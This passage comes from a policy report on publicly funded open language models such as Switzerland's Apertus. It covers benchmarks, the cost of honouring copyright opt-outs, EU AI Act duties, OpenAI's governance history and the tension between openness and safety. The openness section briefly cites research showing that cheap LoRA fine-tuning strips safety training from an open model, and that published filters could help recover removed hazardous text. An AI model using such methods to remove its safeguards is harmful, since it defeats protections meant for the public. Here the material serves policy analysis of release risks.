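| General knowledge in 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

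Llama did better than Apertus on knowledge of Switzerland, but Apertus was better at Romansh, the country's least spoken official language. Apertus scored 44.7 against Llama's 35.6 on a standard measure of translation from the main written form of Romansh into German.

Apertus scored poorly in mathematics and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Apertus had not. They also suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too low. These look like the problems of a new team on a tight schedule. Lack of compute doesn't explain the scores, since Apertus took slightly more compute than Epoch AI's estimate for the much stronger Kimi K2.5. Full openness doesn't explain them either, since OLMo 2 is just as open, has less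 than half as many parameters and did better in mathematics.

#### Version 1.5

The same partners released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, again in two sizes, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It accepts images and sound, can reason before it answers and handles documents four times as long as the first version could. The developers made it by training that version further, and LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* gives a total of up to 19 trillion training tokens.

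Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads. Liip, a Zurich company that tested it for answering citizens' questions, found that version 1.5 had narrowed but not closed the gap with commercial models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

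### What it costs to leave data out

The models in the table differ in too many other ways to show how much Apertus lost by respecting opt-outs. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured the effect of opt-outs directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from a large set of educational web pages and the other from the same set without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Removing those sites made the set 8% smaller.

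The model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8% across ten tests, and the model that ignored them averaged 42.5%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6%. On these results, leaving out the opted-out pages did not reduce general knowledge.

The tests were not very sensitive, though. The first two models both scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on another test, the same as guessing. Scores this close to chance leave little room to measure a loss of knowledge. The compliant model's lead also depends on one test with two possible answers, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, the unrestricted model leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. The safest conclusion is that any difference was too small for this experiment to detect.

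Fan and colleagues did find that the compliant model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to mislead it. They also trained a compliant model a little further, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. When the model had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens, adding the medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. When it had seen only 90 billion tokens, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by less than a point. The benefit of the missing pages may therefore grow with training, so leaving them out could hurt larger models more, but this rests on very few runs.

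Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) describes Meditron FO, the Swiss university EPFL's framework for building fully open medical models, with Apertus as one starting point. The team could ask medical publishers for permission to use their text, but to keep a model fully open it would also have to publish the training data, and few publishers would agree to that.

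Compliance also seems to do the model little harm partly because it is incomplete. In the unrestricted data, 0.354% of documents contained a match of about 50 words with the *New York Times*. Although the newspaper has opted out, 0.267% still contained one after filtering, mostly because other sites had republished its articles.

#### Using only text with permission

A stricter rule would allow only text that is out of copyright or whose owner has given permission in advance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents and old books. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These did about as well as the first two generations of Llama, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text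 with similar amounts of compute. They were relatively good at academic knowledge and programming but weaker at everyday common sense, perhaps because few blog posts about hobbies are openly licensed.

That is a better result than many people expected, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. The Common Pile's eight terabytes hold about 2 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Repeating the data can fill only part of the gap. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated text is almost as useful as new text for up to four passes, after which its value declines quickly. The Common Pile could therefore replace about 8 trillion tokens of new text, which is enough for a model like EuroLLM-22B but far too little for Qwen3.

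Leaving out copyrighted material may weaken models more in small languages, where fewer sites republish the same facts. A public project in Norway trained models with and without such material. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa et al., 2024) found that books and newspapers improved the results overall, though fiction may have made them slightly worse.

#### Whether this holds at the frontier

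Fan and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for larger models. The smaller amount of text shouldn't be a problem. Removing 8% of 15 trillion tokens would raise a 70-billion-parameter model's prediction error by about 0.1%, according to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022. The Apertus team's other training improvements let a small test model reach the same error with 30–40% fewer tokens, so good engineering can easily make up for having 8% fewer.

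The effect on data quality is more worrying. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that sites fully closed to AI crawlers supplied about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, but more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. If more good sites opt out, a test based on the web of January 2025 will underestimate how much honouring opt-outs harms a model.

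Frontier developers also train on more than the open web. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly half a million pirated books. At about 130,000 tokens each, they would provide 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Apertus used, but the settlement cost more than EFAI's entire first phase. A public laboratory can't download pirated books and settle later, so it would have to license books or manage without some of the best long texts.

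### What the EU already requires of everyone

A European public developer would have to follow many of these rules even without a special mandate. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has applied to anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Swiss developers. The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

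The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Duty under the AI Act | What the Apertus team does |
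|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Have a policy for respecting them | Applies them to old crawls too |
| Training data | Publish a summary | Publishes the code to rebuild the data |
| Documentation | Mostly exempt, as an open model | Publishes training code and intermediate versions |
| Recited text | No specific duty in the Act, though a voluntary code covers it | Uses Goldfish loss |
| Safety tests | Only above 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs standard tests and some by hand |

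Apertus goes furthest beyond the law in openness and in its treatment of old web crawls. On safety, the Act requires more of OpenAI and Anthropic than of almost any public programme in Europe, because their largest models are far above the training-compute threshold for its safety duties. Apertus 1.5, at about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just below that threshold, and EUROPA's developers would cross it only if they used most of their computing time for the year on one run. A safety mandate would therefore change more for a mid-sized public model than for a frontier model, which has to meet these duties anyway.

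An ethics mandate could matter more in Canada, whose proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. But a Canadian developer that wanted European users would still have to meet the EU's rules.

The Swiss AI Initiative has become more careful in how it describes its compliance. Its page for the first version of Apertus, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised the model as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the Act's requirements. The newer page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, changes this to "Responsible at Scale" and leaves out the Act, without giving a reason. A regulator can check whether a model is compliant, but irresponsibility is much harder to define. The description of the new model in *Apertus v1.5 8B* adds that the developers respect opt-outs "where possible".

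### When openness and safety conflict

A company can switch off a hosted model if it finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Safety training is also easy to remove. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing it from a model the size of Apertus for less than US$200, after which the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

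Developers can reduce the danger by leaving harmful knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests, and the models resisted learning the missing subject even after a great deal of further training on it. But they could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. Full openness also weakens this approach, because others can easily use a published filter to collect the text it removed.

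Licences can also restrict how a model is used. BLOOM's licence forbade a list of uses, including giving medical advice. Apertus has the Apache 2.0 licence, which forbids almost nothing. EPFL has built medical models on Apertus, which would have been hard under a licence like BLOOM's. Such restrictions deter hospitals and companies that worry about lawsuits, but they don't deter criminals.

The conflict is mild for a laboratory behind the frontier. If Moonshot has already published a stronger model, releasing a weaker European one gives attackers very little. The conflict becomes serious only if the public laboratory reaches the frontier. EUROPA's developers had to promise open weights to win the contest, before anyone knew what their model could do. The Commission could have made release depend on the results of safety tests, with a fallback such as giving the weights only to vetted public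 bodies.

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, but two students published their own copy after six. Delaying a release does less to prevent misuse when other people can build the same model, and that will usually be the case for public laboratories that are behind the frontier.

### Delay and speed

Safety testing puts a laboratory that is already behind the frontier further behind. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. If a European laboratory six months behind did the same, its model would be a year behind when it came out. Even a three-month delay would give the leaders time to increase their training compute by about half.

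Competition has pushed companies to test faster. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. A public laboratory has no shareholders, but ministers may have promised voters a sovereign model by a certain date, and a government worried about losing access to American models might reasonably think that waiting is dangerous too. If a mandate promises safety, openness and sovereignty without ranking them, whoever is in charge when safety tests go badly has to decide whether to delay the model.

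### What the need for money did to OpenAI's mission

OpenAI began in 2015 with a stricter mandate than most governments would write. Its founders wanted it to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

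When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, it tried to protect this mission by capping the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and leaving the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft invested US$1 billion that year and had promised about US$13 billion in total by 2023.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell valuable shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the investors and staff could have left it in charge of a company with almost no employees.

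Investors then asked OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in US$6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank could cut its 2025 investment by billions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have lost control under that plan. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

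OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety.

OpenAI's founders had wanted to be free of the need for profit, but they gave that up in stages, each time because the next model cost more than the last. OpenAI can argue, perhaps rightly, that this served the mission, since the foundation's stake was worth about US$130 billion and a small nonprofit could never have built GPT-5. EFAI has no shares to sell, so it can't follow exactly the same path, but it could still face pressure from a partner that supplied most of its chips or a government that paid most of its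 bills. In the end, the strongest protection OpenAI's nonprofit had was two state officials with the legal power to block the deal. EFAI's founders haven't yet said who could enforce its mission against them.

### From ethics to sovereignty

Governments can also change their priorities. Warso and Keseru trace how the language of EU policy moved from ethics, fundamental rights and transparency to simplification, competitiveness and sovereignty. In 2018 the Commission's answer to American and Chinese competition was "a solid European framework". By 2025, before the AI Act had fully taken effect, the Commission was proposing to narrow some of the Act's high-risk categories and extend deadlines. Warso and Keseru think Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness prompted this reversal.

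Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) finds the same change in von der Leyen's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She presented AI as an economic and geopolitical opportunity, no longer mainly as an ethical or regulatory problem.

The change is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2018 the Commission was already worried about falling behind, and von der Leyen still promised in Paris that European AI would be "a force for good". The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models remain. Ethical terms are still used, but partly as labels. Open Future describes fifteen funding calls, presented under headings such as "trustworthy AI services", that included research on two-dimensional materials and navigation sensors.

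Open Future also doubts that scattered public grants give the EU much influence over which AI systems companies build. If a grant pays for 5% of a project, the recipient can refuse a condition it dislikes and find the money elsewhere. An ethics mandate has much more force when the government pays for nearly everything, as the Swiss did with Apertus. A government can afford that for a US$12 million training run, but a frontier model would cost far more.

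Canada's government has moved in the same direction. Soon after taking office, AI minister Evan Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. A laboratory that expects to exist for ten years should assume that the ministers who wrote its mandate will be out of office for most of that time.

### Whether a mandate wins trust, data and staff

Supporters of ethics mandates expect their restraint to bring benefits. If people trust a model, they may use it and share their data, and good researchers may want to work on it.

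The best evidence for this comes from Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email. Proton has made Apertus 1.5 available in its chatbot, Lumo, and will share feedback with the developers from users who agree (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Companies such as OpenAI improve their models with feedback from millions of people, but the Apertus team had never had any from everyday use. Schlag calls the arrangement "a game changer". Openness probably helped make it possible, because a company that sells privacy would have had trouble offering its customers a model with secret training data.

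Public authorities also use Apertus. The canton of Ticino, for example, translates documents with a version adapted for translation. The model's four million downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it, because one person or an automated program can download it many times.

The evidence on whether an ethics mandate helps a project get data is mixed. In Norway, the National Library could bring large collections of books and newspapers to a public project, and publishers might well have refused a company. But libraries help companies too. In 2025, Harvard released nearly a million old books for anyone to train on, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. A mandate may persuade publishers to share recent work, but respecting opt-outs means giving up a lot of text that competitors use, and nobody has yet shown that the gain is larger than the loss.

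Openness helps recruit academics. The Apertus team lists well over a dozen scientific papers from the project, and young researchers need papers to get jobs. Breaking a promise can drive people away. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which also pays very well, within weeks.

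People won't use a poor model for long just because they trust it. Eamonn Maguire, who directs AI at Proton, says Europe's AI "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it". Users of Proton's Lumo can choose between the Swiss model Apertus and others, so Proton will soon know how many try Apertus and how many keep using it.
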